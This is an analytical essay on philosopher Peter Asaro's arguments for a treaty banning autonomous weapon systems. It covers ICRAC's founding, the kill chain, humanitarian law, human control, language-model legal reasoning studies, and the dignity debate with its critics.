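# Peter Asaro on human judgment, dignity and the case for banning autonomous weapons

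## Peter Asaro, his campaign group and the weapons at issue

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at The New School in New York, argues that nobody may give a machine the authority to decide that a person should die, and that a human must make each such decision with enough time and information to judge it. He wants governments to put this rule into a treaty banning autonomous weapon systems, meaning systems that select targets and start using force against them without a specific human decision.

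The main text is Asaro's *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*. Asaro has a doctorate in the history, philosophy and sociology of science and master's degrees in philosophy and computer science, all from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. According to his university profile, The New School's *Peter Asaro*, he has also worked on robot vision and helped design the natural-language interface of Wolfram Alpha, a website that computes answers to questions.

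In *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, a 2009 interview, Asaro traced his interest in robots to his dissertation on cybernetic models of the brain and to *Love Machine* (2001), his documentary about emotional robots. The film led to an invitation to write about robot ethics. When he read up on the field, he found philosophers working on "artificial moral agents", programs meant to make moral decisions. He said robot ethics should instead work out how to keep real robots from harming real people. He saw the military, by far the best-funded area of robotics, as the most likely place for such harm.

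Asaro is now Professor of Media Studies at The New School and chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), the campaigning group of scholars he co-founded. His university profile lists him as co-chair, but ICRAC's list of officers shows him as the only chair.

### The founding of ICRAC

ICRAC began with four people who had read one another's papers: Asaro; Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at Dortmund; Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at Sheffield; and Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia. They met in Sheffield in September 2009, one of them over an electronic link. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recalled in *Armed military robots* that autonomous robot weapons had been appearing in the roadmaps of all the US forces since the early 2000s, but that states had not yet discussed the ethical and humanitarian side of these weapons with one another.

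In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) the four called for an urgent international discussion of arms control for military robots, and they proposed five subjects for it:

- the potential of such machines to lower the threshold of armed conflict;
- a prohibition on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous unmanned systems, since "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people";
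- limits on the range and weapons of remotely controlled systems, and on deploying them in ways that threaten other states;
- a ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons;
- a ban on robot weapons in space.

Only the second item is about who decides to kill. The founders also worried about stability between states, and much of their list would apply to a drone with a human pilot. When Asaro quoted the statement in 2012, he kept the item on autonomous systems and left out the other four.

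In the autumn of 2010 ICRAC held a workshop in Berlin, where a majority voted for a longer text and twenty-one participants, including Asaro, signed it. The signatories called it unacceptable for machines to decide on any application of force in war, whether it injures or kills, and insisted that at least one person be responsible for each such decision. They allowed exceptions where automation in weapons has long been customary or where people need it for protection against immediate threats. The second exception could cover many missile defences.

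Human Rights Watch approached ICRAC in February 2012, and that October the two met several other groups in New York and agreed to campaign for a treaty. They launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots from the UK Parliament in April 2013. States held their first multilateral meeting on the subject in Geneva in May 2014. Sharkey (2014) then announced in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission* that the group had achieved the first part of its mission, which was to start the discussion.

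ICRAC, a non-governmental association of academics and other experts, is easy to confuse with the ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross. The ICRC is the humanitarian organisation in Geneva that visits prisoners of war and, unlike ICRAC, has a formal role under the Geneva Conventions. It also adds to the confusion that the ICRC's journal published Asaro's article and that the ICRC has its own position on autonomous weapons.

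### What makes a weapon autonomous

Asaro's 2012 definition covers any system capable of choosing a target and starting a potentially lethal attack without direct human supervision and direct human involvement in the decision. He writes "system" because the parts may be far apart. A surveillance drone in one place could send data to a computer in a second, which directs a guided weapon in a third, and the three together would meet the definition. Read literally, the word "capable" would also include a weapon with a fully automatic mode, even while the crew keeps that mode switched off.

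To tell whether a weapon falls under the definition, Asaro looks at the steps that lead to a strike. The US Air Force calls them the "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A crew finds something that may be worth attacking, fixes its position and tracks it as it moves. Somebody then targets it, which means deciding to attack it and choosing how. The crew engages it by firing, and afterwards assesses the damage.

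Four of the six steps could go to a machine without making the system autonomous in Asaro's sense. Software may spot a vehicle, work out its coordinates, follow it along a road and later compare images from before and after the strike. Asaro considers a system autonomous if it automates either "target" or "engage" independently of direct human control, because at those two steps somebody has to decide whether to use force against a particular person. Military writers distinguish a "human in the loop", who takes part in the decision, from a "human on the loop", who supervises systems that carry out many of the steps themselves. Asaro judges supervised systems by the same test, which is whether a person still controls those two steps.

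A remotely piloted drone such as the Predator or the Reaper falls outside the definition. It can take off, land, follow GPS waypoints and circle a spot by itself, and its missiles home in on a laser, but people choose the target and fire.

A landmine is harder to classify. Whoever laid it chose the ground, but nobody decides to kill the particular person who steps on it. In that sense a mine starts lethal force without a specific human decision, so Asaro's wording covers it. He calls mines "precursors" of autonomous weapons, along with certain guided missiles and some automatic defence systems, and he expects treaty negotiators to debate which borderline cases to include or exempt. Anti-personnel mines are already covered by the Ottawa Treaty, but automatic defence systems are a more awkward case. In 2003, as Asaro recounted, Patriot missile batteries in automatic mode mistook a British Tornado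 and an American F-18 for enemy missiles and shot both down.

Now suppose that the drone's operators send it to patrol a district under software control. The software compares the camera images with a target profile, the set of sensor data that a weapon treats as indicating a target, and the drone fires on a match without anyone confirming it. The machine now carries out both of the steps that matter to Asaro, which makes this a clear case of what he wants banned. The aircraft, the missile and the damage may be identical to those of a Reaper strike. Earlier arms-control treaties dealt with particular weapons and their effects, whereas his would deal with how the decision to use a weapon is made.

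Asaro describes these weapons in two ways. In the passage on the kill chain, automating either target selection or the start of force is enough, but he later describes the class as systems that select targets *and* start the use of force. If software lists the targets and an officer fires at each, the first description may cover the system, but the second does not. Asaro would want to know whether the officer really considers each target, since he regards a hurried, badly trained person who confirms targets on a screen as little better than an automaton.

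Another hard case is a mission against a target that people have already chosen, such as a building that planners could destroy with either a cruise missile or an autonomous robot. In the 2009 interview Asaro called this case "much trickier", because people had by then made much of the decision. He thought using the robot would make little difference if those people were exactly as accountable for the result as they would be with a missile. But he worried that if the building turned out to be a school, they might escape blame by pointing to a safety mechanism in the robot.

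### The law he argues from

Asaro bases his proposed ban on existing law. International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict and includes the Geneva Conventions. Three of its principles recur in his work, and his example of a military installation next to a school helps distinguish them.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objects. They may aim at the installation but never at the school. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage, so attackers must hold back if the blast would kill many children for a small gain. Military necessity permits only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires, and attacking the installation serves no such purpose if the enemy has abandoned it for good.

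In the 2009 interview, Asaro mostly used "proportionality" in a sense from moral philosophy, that violence must fit the injustice it answers. A country whose fishing grounds a neighbour keeps raiding might be justified in sinking a boat, but would not be in bombing the neighbour's capital. By 2012 he was discussing the legal rule, though he still weighed the lives of combatants, while the treaty rule counts only harm to civilians.

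The human right to life protects everyone against arbitrary killing, in peacetime as well as in war, so Asaro would apply his principle to police, border guards and prison guards too. The Martens Clause, a treaty provision dating from 1899, keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. It appeals to opponents of autonomous weapons because it gives them a legal argument even without a treaty on the subject. Asaro devoted a 2016 book chapter to the clause.

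### Two papers from before the campaign

Asaro had worked out parts of his position before he helped found ICRAC. "How just could a robot war be?" (2008) is an essay in just war theory, the philosophical study of when it is just to start a war and how soldiers may justly fight it. Asaro tried to apply the American philosopher Michael Walzer's version of the theory to robots. He found that autonomous weapons are neither wholly acceptable nor wholly unacceptable under Walzer's principles, and that there are deep contradictions between those principles and common intuitions about machines that fight.

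In the 2012 article, Asaro returned to his earlier concern about how wars start. A government that sends machines risks fewer of its own soldiers, so it faces less political damage from going to war and may do so more readily. Autonomous systems could also open fire or escalate a clash when no leader had decided to. Asaro compared this danger to the stock-market "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, in which automated high-speed trading accelerated a 1,000-point fall in the Dow Jones average.

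His example in 2009 was the American drone campaign in Pakistan. Without drones, he argued, the United States would have needed Pakistan's open consent or a wider official war zone, or else would have had to commit an act of war or risk losing pilots and commandos in covert raids. But people flew those drones, and the lower risk to one's own side comes from distance, whoever or whatever picks the target. This argument therefore counts against armed drones in general, and only the danger of unintended escalation gives a special reason to ban autonomous ones. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) describes the impact of unmanned weapons on leaders' readiness to use lethal force as still unclear.

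Asaro said in the interview that just war theory, as Walzer presents it, offers no definitive argument against any military technology that both sides consent to use on each other. That may be why he bases the 2012 case on human rights and humanitarian law.

Asaro (2009), in *Modeling the moral user*, treated the ethics of remotely operated weapons as a design problem. He compared his approach with two others. Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot who taught interface design at MIT, wanted engineers to agree on values, such as limiting civilian deaths, and to compare rival designs against them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", software that applies the laws of war and stops a robot that is about to break them. Asaro objected that both methods put ethics into a black box, whereas people facing a real decision consider other options and points of view before they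 judge what is right. He doubted that a gun that will not fire at innocent people makes its owner more ethical, even though it makes the owner less likely to shoot them.

Asaro proposed starting with research into what information operators actually use when they decide to kill, and how emotion, empathy and stress affect those decisions. Designers would then build the interface around the findings. The system should filter and organise information when operators have too much of it, and show when and how a report was obtained when they can't tell how far to trust it. The design could even include Arkin's governor, which would give a warning that operators would have to override deliberately.

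The interviewer raised the problem that data may soon arrive faster than any person can handle. Asaro replied that supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s, had said the same about nuclear attack. He argued that if an attack is very improbable and an automatic system can malfunction in many ways, the malfunction may be the greater danger. This argument works for rare catastrophes but is weaker for rockets or small drones that troops may face every day. Asaro granted that there is no easy way to measure the long-term risks he was weighing against the gains in safety.

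In the same interview he already wanted an international ban, with "significant human involvement" in every use of lethal force, but he left the meaning of "significant" open for discussion. He also admitted that researchers did not yet understand how operators make these decisions, so the 2009 paper was more a research programme than a finished design. In 2012 he reused an answer from the paper to respond to those who expect machines to identify civilians better than soldiers can. He proposed building such a machine and having it advise the soldier.

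## Why he holds that a decision to kill needs human judgment

Many opponents of autonomous weapons point to the mistakes machines make, and their case weakens whenever the software improves. Asaro wanted an argument that would hold even against a machine that outperformed every soldier. He did not number its steps, but in the 2012 article it runs roughly as follows:

1. The laws of war presuppose human agents. They require combatants to think about what their actions may cost other people, and to use compassion and judgment.
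2. Applying these laws takes interpretation. The right reading depends on the situation and can change from one day to the next in the same war.
3. Due process, the right to a fair procedure before the state overrides somebody's rights, is a right to human deliberation. It lets people question a rule, and whether it fits their case, by appealing to somebody who can understand them.
4. Commanders may pass authority only to agents who can bear responsibility for using it, and a machine cannot.
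5. The authority to start lethal force therefore cannot pass to a machine, however well the machine performs.

The last step is Asaro's non-delegation principle. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, obliges attackers to take precautions to protect civilians. In a talk summarised in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), the record of an expert meeting in Geneva, Asaro inferred from this article that a commander must reason morally about the possible harm before every attack, though he granted that its drafters had not envisioned an algorithm making the decision. The drafters of the Conventions surely had human soldiers in mind, but it doesn't follow that they forbade anything else.

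*The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay on ICRAC's website that the group did not endorse, raises the possibility that a commander could do that reasoning before releasing a weapon that then picks its own targets. A commander who knows the machine's limits might accept the risk that it will misread a situation, much as commanders accept that risk with their soldiers. The essay still supports a ban, but it bases this on human control as a new principle that need not be derived from existing law. That position is easier to defend than Asaro's claim that existing law already requires human control.

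Due process fits a courtroom better than a battlefield. An accused person can answer the charge, but a soldier gets no hearing before a pilot bombs him. The due process argument is stronger for police and border guards, who can often arrest a suspect and let a court decide the case. The EU's AI Act takes a position close to Asaro's on the courts themselves. It classes judicial AI as high-risk and requires human supervision, as *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) points out.

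The step about responsibility conflicts with one of Asaro's own examples. He writes that when people switch on cruise control or an autopilot, we still hold them responsible for that choice. By the same reasoning, a commander who releases an autonomous weapon has used a tool without delegating anything. Asaro does mention one relevant difference, that a weapon might behave so unpredictably that it would be unfair to blame the operator. But this worry shrinks as machines become more reliable, so it can't support a principle meant to hold however well they perform.

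### The driver of an ammunition truck

Asaro's main example of interpretation comes from the principle of distinction. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they "directly participate in hostilities". Melzer, in *Interpretive Guidance*, a text he wrote for the ICRC in 2009, explained how to recognise such participation. His recommendations express the ICRC's position and do not change binding law. An act must pass all three of the following tests:

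- **Threshold of harm:** the act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
- **Direct causation:** the act is likely to cause that harm in one causal step, or forms an integral part of a specific military operation that does.
- **Belligerent nexus:** the purpose of the act is to support one party to the conflict by harming another.

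Suppose a civilian drives a truckload of shells to an active gun position at the front. The delivery helps the guns keep firing, so it is likely to harm the enemy's operations. The driver fires nothing himself, but according to the ICRC guidance, his delivery would "almost certainly" count as an integral part of the fighting. Its purpose is also to help one side against the other. He therefore meets all three tests, and the enemy is allowed to target him.

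If the driver takes the same shells from a factory to a port, for shipment to a storehouse in the war zone, his act does not meet the test of direct causation. The truck is still a lawful target, but attackers must count his probable death as civilian harm when they judge proportionality. A driver who does not know that his truck contains a remote-controlled bomb also keeps his protection, even though the operation has a belligerent purpose.

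From the air these trucks could look identical. An observer would need to know where each is going, what is happening there and, in the last case, what the driver knows. Asaro concludes that the tests guide a moral agent through several layers of judgment and cannot be used as a rule for sorting targets. Specialists disagree about the tests. The experts the ICRC consulted could not agree whether people who build improvised bombs for armed groups are participating directly. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasted the ICRC's overall approach with that of the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*.

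But Asaro makes the tests sound more psychological than they are. He says that an attacker must grasp the social and psychological setting in which a person's intentions count as military. Under the guidance, belligerent nexus depends on the objective purpose of the act and generally not on the person's state of mind, and attackers must infer that purpose from facts that others could verify. When in doubt, attackers must also presume that a civilian is protected. A machine that could not find out where the truck was going could comply by holding its fire, though this might make it a poor weapon.

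### Arkin's governor and Asaro's reply

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, wanted to build that kind of restraint into software with an "ethical governor", which Asaro had already criticised in 2009. Programmers would translate humanitarian law, the rules of engagement and the commander's orders into constraints, and the governor would block any attack that violated one.

Arkin told the same ICRC meeting that robots could eventually obey the law better than soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait where a frightened soldier would shoot. It feels no anger and can combine data from many sensors quickly. It also need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. As an example, Arkin cited the American warship USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a disaster that people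 attribute to this tendency.

He did not expect such robots soon. His prototype had run only in simulation, and he wanted to use the robots alongside soldiers in narrowly defined situations. He supported a moratorium but thought an outright ban was premature. He argued that if a robot broke the law less often than soldiers, it would save civilian lives, and there might then be a moral duty to use it.

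Asaro answered in 2012 that such a machine could "just as easily" advise a soldier as replace one. Whether this works depends on how much power the human reviewer has. Suppose software wrongly marks two of 100 civilians near a planned attack as combatants. If an officer can only cancel strikes that the software proposes, at most two civilians will die through mistaken identity, and a careful officer may save both. If the officer can also order strikes on people the software has cleared, and wrongly does so five times, as many as seven could die.

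Armies could avoid this by requiring the officer and the software to agree before anyone fires. That would give the software a veto, which the non-delegation principle allows because it only forbids machines to *start* lethal force. For the same reason, it allows a missile that breaks off its attack when it detects people near the target too late for a human to intervene. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* treats such a missile as a hard case because the machine would in effect be deciding whether to kill. For Asaro it should be an easy case, because a person has already decided to attack and the machine can only spare lives.

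Requiring human review does more harm when a delay could kill people. Suppose gunmen are driving towards a shelter full of civilians, and jamming has cut the radio link to a drone overhead whose software has correctly identified them. Asaro's principle requires the drone to hold its fire, so the people in the shelter may die. The software can't advise a human instead, because the link is down, so "just as easily" is wrong for this case. Asaro would have to say that the rule is justified despite such deaths.

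His 2014 talk contains the beginnings of such a defence. He said that supporters of the weapons must show that civilians will probably, not just possibly, be better protected once the technology has spread around the world. Only a handful of countries formally review the legality of new weapons, and he thought better protection unlikely. A general rule can be right even if it leads to the wrong decision at the shelter. But this defence depends on a forecast, and Asaro acknowledged that the question is ultimately empirical.

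### What computers could not do in 2012

Asaro distinguished the empirical question of whether a machine could make these decisions acceptably from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all. He answered both in 2012, and his empirical answers have held up much less well than his moral ones. He wrote that legal judgment means drawing insight from incompatible points of view, which no known computer system could do, and that human judgment exceeds any conceivable system of fixed rules. In 2014 he called moral reasoning "impossible for algorithms".

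Language models learn from huge quantities of text rather than following hand-written legal rules, so the remark about fixed rules no longer describes the leading systems. They can also apply vague legal standards. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to twenty-five questions about what is reasonable, and found that the models tracked human judgments fairly well. "Reasonable" is an open standard much like "excessive" in the proportionality rule, and Asaro had thought computers could not apply such standards.

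The same comparison gives some reason for caution, because the models' answers varied far less than people's and leaned towards governments and corporations. On a question about immigrant detention, the model's answer was higher than the human one in about 94% of pairings. A model's odd idea of what is "excessive" would recur in every weapon that ran it, whereas a soldier's affects only his own attacks. A lean towards governments would be especially worrying in a weapon that a government uses.

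Other tests give a mixed picture:

- *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model scored 70 to 74 points on the knowledge part of a qualifying exam for a Polish appeals body, where the examiners expected more than 90%. Their legal reasoning was accurate less than 40% of the time. Newer models have since superseded them.
- *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that prestige swayed models less than it sways people, but that models had a stronger tendency to think well of somebody for being a victim.
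- *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three AI models and three people grade legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the models reached 0.41 with one another when they graded comprehensiveness, and the people only 0.09. Each model's grades matched the human average only weakly.

The last result is less damaging to the models than it looks. When human graders barely agree with one another, their average is a poor standard of correctness, so a model that departs from it is not necessarily wrong. Their disagreement also makes it harder to say what human performance a machine would have to match.

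These tests all supply the facts in writing, but a weapon has to establish them from sensor data while an enemy tries to deceive it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) comes closer to the military problem by running language models through simulated conflicts. It counts how often they choose purely civilian targets, which appears to violate distinction. It also counts attacks on dual-use infrastructure, which serves both civilians and the military. Those attacks may be lawful, so a high count shows only how often someone would need to assess proportionality carefully, not whether the model assessed it correctly.

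Asaro's moral claim does not depend on any of these results. He wrote in 2012 that no measure of performance should lead us to accept a machine in place of the human who decides about a person's rights. By 2025 he had also raised an objection to the way machines learn, which would apply even to a model that passed every exam. ICRAC's *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), which he delivered that May, says that training an algorithm to learn values from a dataset means giving up human responsibility for setting them.

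### Can anyone put a number on a life?

The 2025 statement applies this idea to proportionality. Judging whether an attack is proportionate requires weighing the target's value to a military objective, and that objective's value to the overall strategy, against the value of a power station to a town and, above all, the value of human lives. These values are "not intrinsically numerical or quantitative in nature", according to the statement, so the numbers a programmer assigns to them are "arbitrary at best". Only a moral agent who has lived a human life can understand these values.

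This is a good objection to a program that assigns a fixed numerical value to a civilian's life. It applies less to a language model, which can discuss a case in words without anyone having entered such a value, although its underlying computation is still numerical. Human commanders may not have a firmer basis for their decisions. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* notes that they have little objective basis for calling harm "excessive" beyond examples and precedents, which programmers could also put in a database.

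Asaro made the point better in 2012. He wrote that the values in a proportionality judgment are not fixed and that making the judgment partly sets them. On this view, a commander who calls off an attack because of the families next door helps decide how much those lives count in war, and Asaro thinks only people have the standing to decide that. A machine could still accurately predict what most commanders would say.

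### When is a killing arbitrary?

Human rights law forbids *arbitrary* killing, and Asaro uses that word to connect his moral claim with the law. His claim has grown stronger over time. In 2012 he wrote that a decision to kill is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary, and that there is "no way to guarantee" this without human control. In 2014 he said that any killing without meaningful human control would be "by definition, arbitrary", though it might be lawful under existing humanitarian law. The 2025 statement says that any life lost to an algorithm's decision is "by definition, taken arbitrarily".

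In the 2012 version, Asaro argues that without human control there is no guarantee that a killing is not arbitrary. This standard is too strict, because human control doesn't guarantee it either. Soldiers sometimes kill out of panic or revenge. Asaro could reply that human control is necessary but not sufficient, as he says elsewhere in the article. But he would then need a different reason why it is necessary, since the lack of a guarantee applies to human decisions too.

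The later version avoids this difficulty by assuming what Asaro set out to show. If "arbitrary" means "not decided by a moral agent", then every killing by an algorithm is arbitrary, but someone who doubts that such killings are wrong doesn't have to accept that arbitrary killing in that sense is wrong. If the word keeps its legal meaning, the claim that a killing was arbitrary needs evidence about how it came about, which a definition can't supply.

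The legal meaning of "arbitrary" is broad. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, interprets the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A killing can be arbitrary even if domestic law permits it, because the term includes injustice, unpredictability and lack of due process, as well as reasonableness, necessity and proportionality. Human Rights Watch, Asaro's ally in the campaign, uses the word similarly when it argues that mass surveillance for developing these weapons would be arbitrary because it is neither necessary nor proportionate.

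Two passages in the general comment count against Asaro's argument. The Committee considers lethal force that complies with humanitarian law to be "in general, not arbitrary". It also says that states should not develop and use autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment unless they have established that such use conforms with the right to life and other international law. If every killing by such a weapon were arbitrary by definition, no state could meet that condition.

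Other passages support Asaro's view. The Committee generally considers a death sentence arbitrary if the trial was unfair, and it makes no exception for guilty prisoners. So a flawed procedure can make a killing arbitrary even when the right person is killed, which is close to what Asaro says about machines. The Committee also treats any killing based on discrimination as automatically arbitrary. It could in principle treat killing by algorithm the same way, but it would need an independent argument that the procedure is unfair to the person killed.

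In a 2014 talk, Asaro argued that an algorithm without social and moral understanding cannot tell whether its own rules for identifying a "lawful target" justify using force in a particular case. A soldier who finds that a man matching the description is trying to surrender can see that the description no longer settles whether to use force. This is a real reason to want a person present, but it depends on what machines can understand, so evidence about AI judgment is relevant to it.

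### What the human has to do

In 2012 Asaro argued that anyone who decides to use lethal force must have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and that others must be able to hold that person accountable. He blamed the designers of any system that forces people to decide without these things. He argued that although we make allowances for soldiers who judge badly under pressure, we should not use those allowances as the standard for designing weapons.

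ICRAC later turned this into a proposal for diplomats. A statement that Asaro delivered for the group in March 2019 set three conditions for control over weapons:

1. A commander or operator has full awareness of the target area in every attack, and can react to anything that has changed since the planning.
2. That person takes an active mental part in every attack, with enough time to consider the nature of the target, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental or accidental harm may follow.
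3. There is a means of suspending or aborting every attack quickly.

ICRAC offered these three conditions as a starting point for negotiations. They include the power to abort, which was not in Asaro's 2012 list, but leave out training. The statement covers responsibility separately, as a matter for the international rules that apply after an attack. ICRAC also asks for weapons that cannot, by design, operate without meaningful human control, so that the operator's good conduct is not the only safeguard.

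A strict reading of the conditions would exclude much ordinary warfare, because artillery crews rarely have full awareness of the place their shells will hit and cannot call a shell back. Asaro conceded in 2014 that people who fire artillery do not consciously target each person they may hit, but he thought it enough that a human who understands the weapon and its likely effects makes the targeting decision. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon over a small area for a few minutes might claim the same understanding.

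Having enough time may be the hardest condition to meet. In another statement that Asaro delivered in May 2025, ICRAC warned that some systems already generate lists of targets faster than people can check whether attacking them is lawful, though it gave no figures. An officer who had to review 240 targets in an eight-hour shift would have two minutes for each. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had told the 2014 meeting that people tend to defer to computers even on value judgments, for which computers are ill-suited. The computer that Asaro recommends as an adviser could therefore end up making the decision, with the officer merely approving it, unless the army limits how many targets each officer has to review.

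## The argument from human dignity and its critics

In the 2012 article, Asaro mentions dignity only in the first sentence of the conclusion, where he lists it with morality, justice and law as something we can preserve only if we refuse to let an automated system decide to take a life. He does not define the word or explain how such a system would violate dignity. Critics still quote that sentence as his dignity argument, although he made a fuller case in talks and statements from 2014 onwards. Writers on autonomous weapons use "human dignity" to mean roughly the worth that every person has, which forbids treating anyone as a mere object, but they disagree about what follows from it.

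### The ICRC talk of March 2014

At the ICRC's expert meeting in Geneva, Asaro examined autonomous weapons through four moral theories before turning to dignity. He thought no single theory was correct, but that each captured part of how people reason and that all four pointed towards a ban.

On consequences, he doubted that civilians would be better protected and warned of political instability, hacking and unintended attacks. On rights, he distinguished what the law permits from what a soldier should do. Humanitarian law lets soldiers kill any enemy combatant who is still in the fight, but if an attack can succeed without killing a particular enemy, it is better to spare him. On virtue, he feared that operators would lose the chance to exercise moral character.

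Asaro also defended the revulsion people feel at death by machine, which some dismiss as the "ugh" factor. He said the rule against weapons that cause superfluous injury began as a widespread sense that certain wounds were wrong and militarily pointless, which lawyers later put into words. The phrase "meaningful human control" could put this revulsion into words too, if most people share it.

The agreement among these theories is less impressive than it sounds, because much of it depends on whether the weapons would do more harm than good, whether most people feel this revulsion, and whether operators would lose anything, which are all questions of fact. A case for a ban that holds even against a machine that outperforms every soldier has to rest on rights and dignity.

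Asaro introduced dignity by observing that the law already cares how and why people die. Whether a civilian's death is a tragic accident or a war crime depends on the intentions of those who ordered the attack and carried it out. But people also order attacks by autonomous weapons, and a court could examine their intentions too, so this example does not show what is missing when a machine selects the target. His answers to that, in the 2014 talk and in the statement he delivered for ICRAC in May 2025, come to three claims:

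- Before we kill people, we owe them consideration by a being that understands what a life is.
- A target profile for people treats them as objects, and whoever builds one authorises their killing in advance.
- Killing by machine lowers the worth of everyone, as slavery and torture do.

### Consideration for the person killed

According to the 2025 statement, dignity requires "that we consider a human as human", and no machine can do this for us. The claim applies even when the machine picks the right target. On this view, if two enemy soldiers died from identical shots at the same moment, only the one selected by software would have been denied this consideration.

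Christof Heyns, the former UN rapporteur, made a similar argument. Amanda Sharkey (2019), a computer scientist at Sheffield, recounts it in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*. He held that the weapon reduces its target to an object to be destroyed, with no chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity. Heyns (2017) drew on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which ties the right to life to dignity. His argument fits a checkpoint, where a frightened man can plead with a guard, better than an air strike, where the target can't plead with the bomber crew. Asaro asks only that somebody consider the victim, whether or not the victim knows about it. Heyns was also more cautious than Asaro at the 2014 meeting, where he said that the potential effect on dignity meant there would have to be very good reasons for deploying the weapons.

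In another talk in April 2014, Asaro said that people deserve a valid reason before they lose their lives. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, objected that soldiers have killed one another for millennia without giving reasons, and that humanitarian law does not require any. Civilians who die in a proportionate attack never learn the reasoning behind it either. But Asaro can reply that a valid reason must exist and somebody must have weighed it, even if the victim is never told.

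A more awkward objection is that bullets and bombs do not understand life either. The philosopher Patrick Lin spoke to the CCW's experts about human rights in April 2015 and adapted his testimony for Defense One as *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015). According to Amanda Sharkey, he raised doubts about the dignity argument and concluded that the concept of dignity needed clarifying. The natural reply to the objection is that any respect comes from the person who fires the bullet. Schwarz and Renic extend this reply in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) to "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot into an area without knowing who is there. They argue that those soldiers still understand what it means to kill a person, even if they know nothing about the particular one. But a commander who releases an autonomous weapon understands that too. To separate the two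 cases, Asaro has to say how close a human decision must come to the individual victim, and his acceptance of artillery shows that it need not come very close.

Soldiers, too, often kill without considering the people they kill. Saxon quotes a man who fought on the Somme in 1916 and remembered Germans climbing out of their trenches with their hands up: "To us they had to be killed." Adam Saxton, another critic whom Amanda Sharkey discusses, pointed out that war generally compromises dignity because armies sacrifice people for military objectives. Ariadna Pop made a related point on the ICRC's blog in 2018. In Sharkey's summary, Pop argued that if dignity rests on our ability to govern our own lives, a view associated with Kant, then any force that interferes with this ability would violate dignity, whoever or whatever used it.

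Schwarz and Renic answer that critics of these weapons need not think soldiers are good. The man on the Somme failed in a duty he could have met, whereas a machine can't have one. That is why we would blame him and not the machine. But the dead Germans received no consideration from him, just as they would have received none from a machine. The claim is therefore more convincing as a duty on those who kill than as a benefit to their victims.

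In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow (2016), who founded ICRAC with Asaro, tried to explain why enemies have such a duty to each other. He argued that people trying to kill each other still stand in a relationship between persons, and that respect for the enemy's humanity requires at least that somebody take responsibility for the decision to kill him. He thought this argument was strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only the soldier's means of killing, what counts as respect depends partly on convention.

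The law recognises some insults that depend on custom, including some that the victim can't feel. Saxon argues that courts usually treat killing and degradation as separate wrongs, and cites the Yugoslavia tribunal's finding that murder in itself is not an outrage upon personal dignity. But he also reports that the International Criminal Court applies this offence to the abuse of corpses and takes the victim's culture into account. Customs change, however, and if a generation grew up with autonomous weapons and saw no insult in them, Sparrow's argument from convention would lose its force.

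### Kahn's responsible combatant

In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Kahn (2022) proposed a test that a machine could pass. An action in a just war shows basic respect for dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants and minimizes incidental harm to them. A machine passes if it acts as a responsible combatant would, regardless of what it understands.

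Kahn imagines an officer who must capture a position to win a just war. The only soldiers available will probably attack civilians, but the officer also has robots that can tell civilians from combatants very accurately. Kahn thinks the officer may send the robots, and must send them if taking the position would also prevent large-scale atrocities. In that emergency, he thinks the officer must send the robots even if well-behaved soldiers are available, provided the robots are more accurate than those soldiers and nothing else counts against using them.

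He takes seriously the idea that such weapons express contempt. He observes that most people would happily send an autonomous robot to clear vermin from a derelict building, but many balk at sending one to kill human beings. He grants for the sake of argument that using one against soldiers treats them like vermin. But he distinguishes a less urgent kind of dignity from basic dignity, which torture and slavery violate by damaging a person's ability to live a self-directed life. In his view, failing to protect civilians probably violates basic dignity, while contempt for combatants violates the less urgent kind, so protecting civilians comes first.

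Kahn's argument depends mainly on this ranking, which he admits he states "rather dogmatically". Apart from necessity, his test concerns only the treatment of civilians, so it leaves out the enemy soldier whose dignity is in dispute. The officer might also have a third option, remotely operated weapons. Asaro pointed out in 2012 that these already remove soldiers from danger, and so from many of the pressures that lead them to commit crimes. Kahn's example therefore counts against a ban only where people can't control the robots from a distance.

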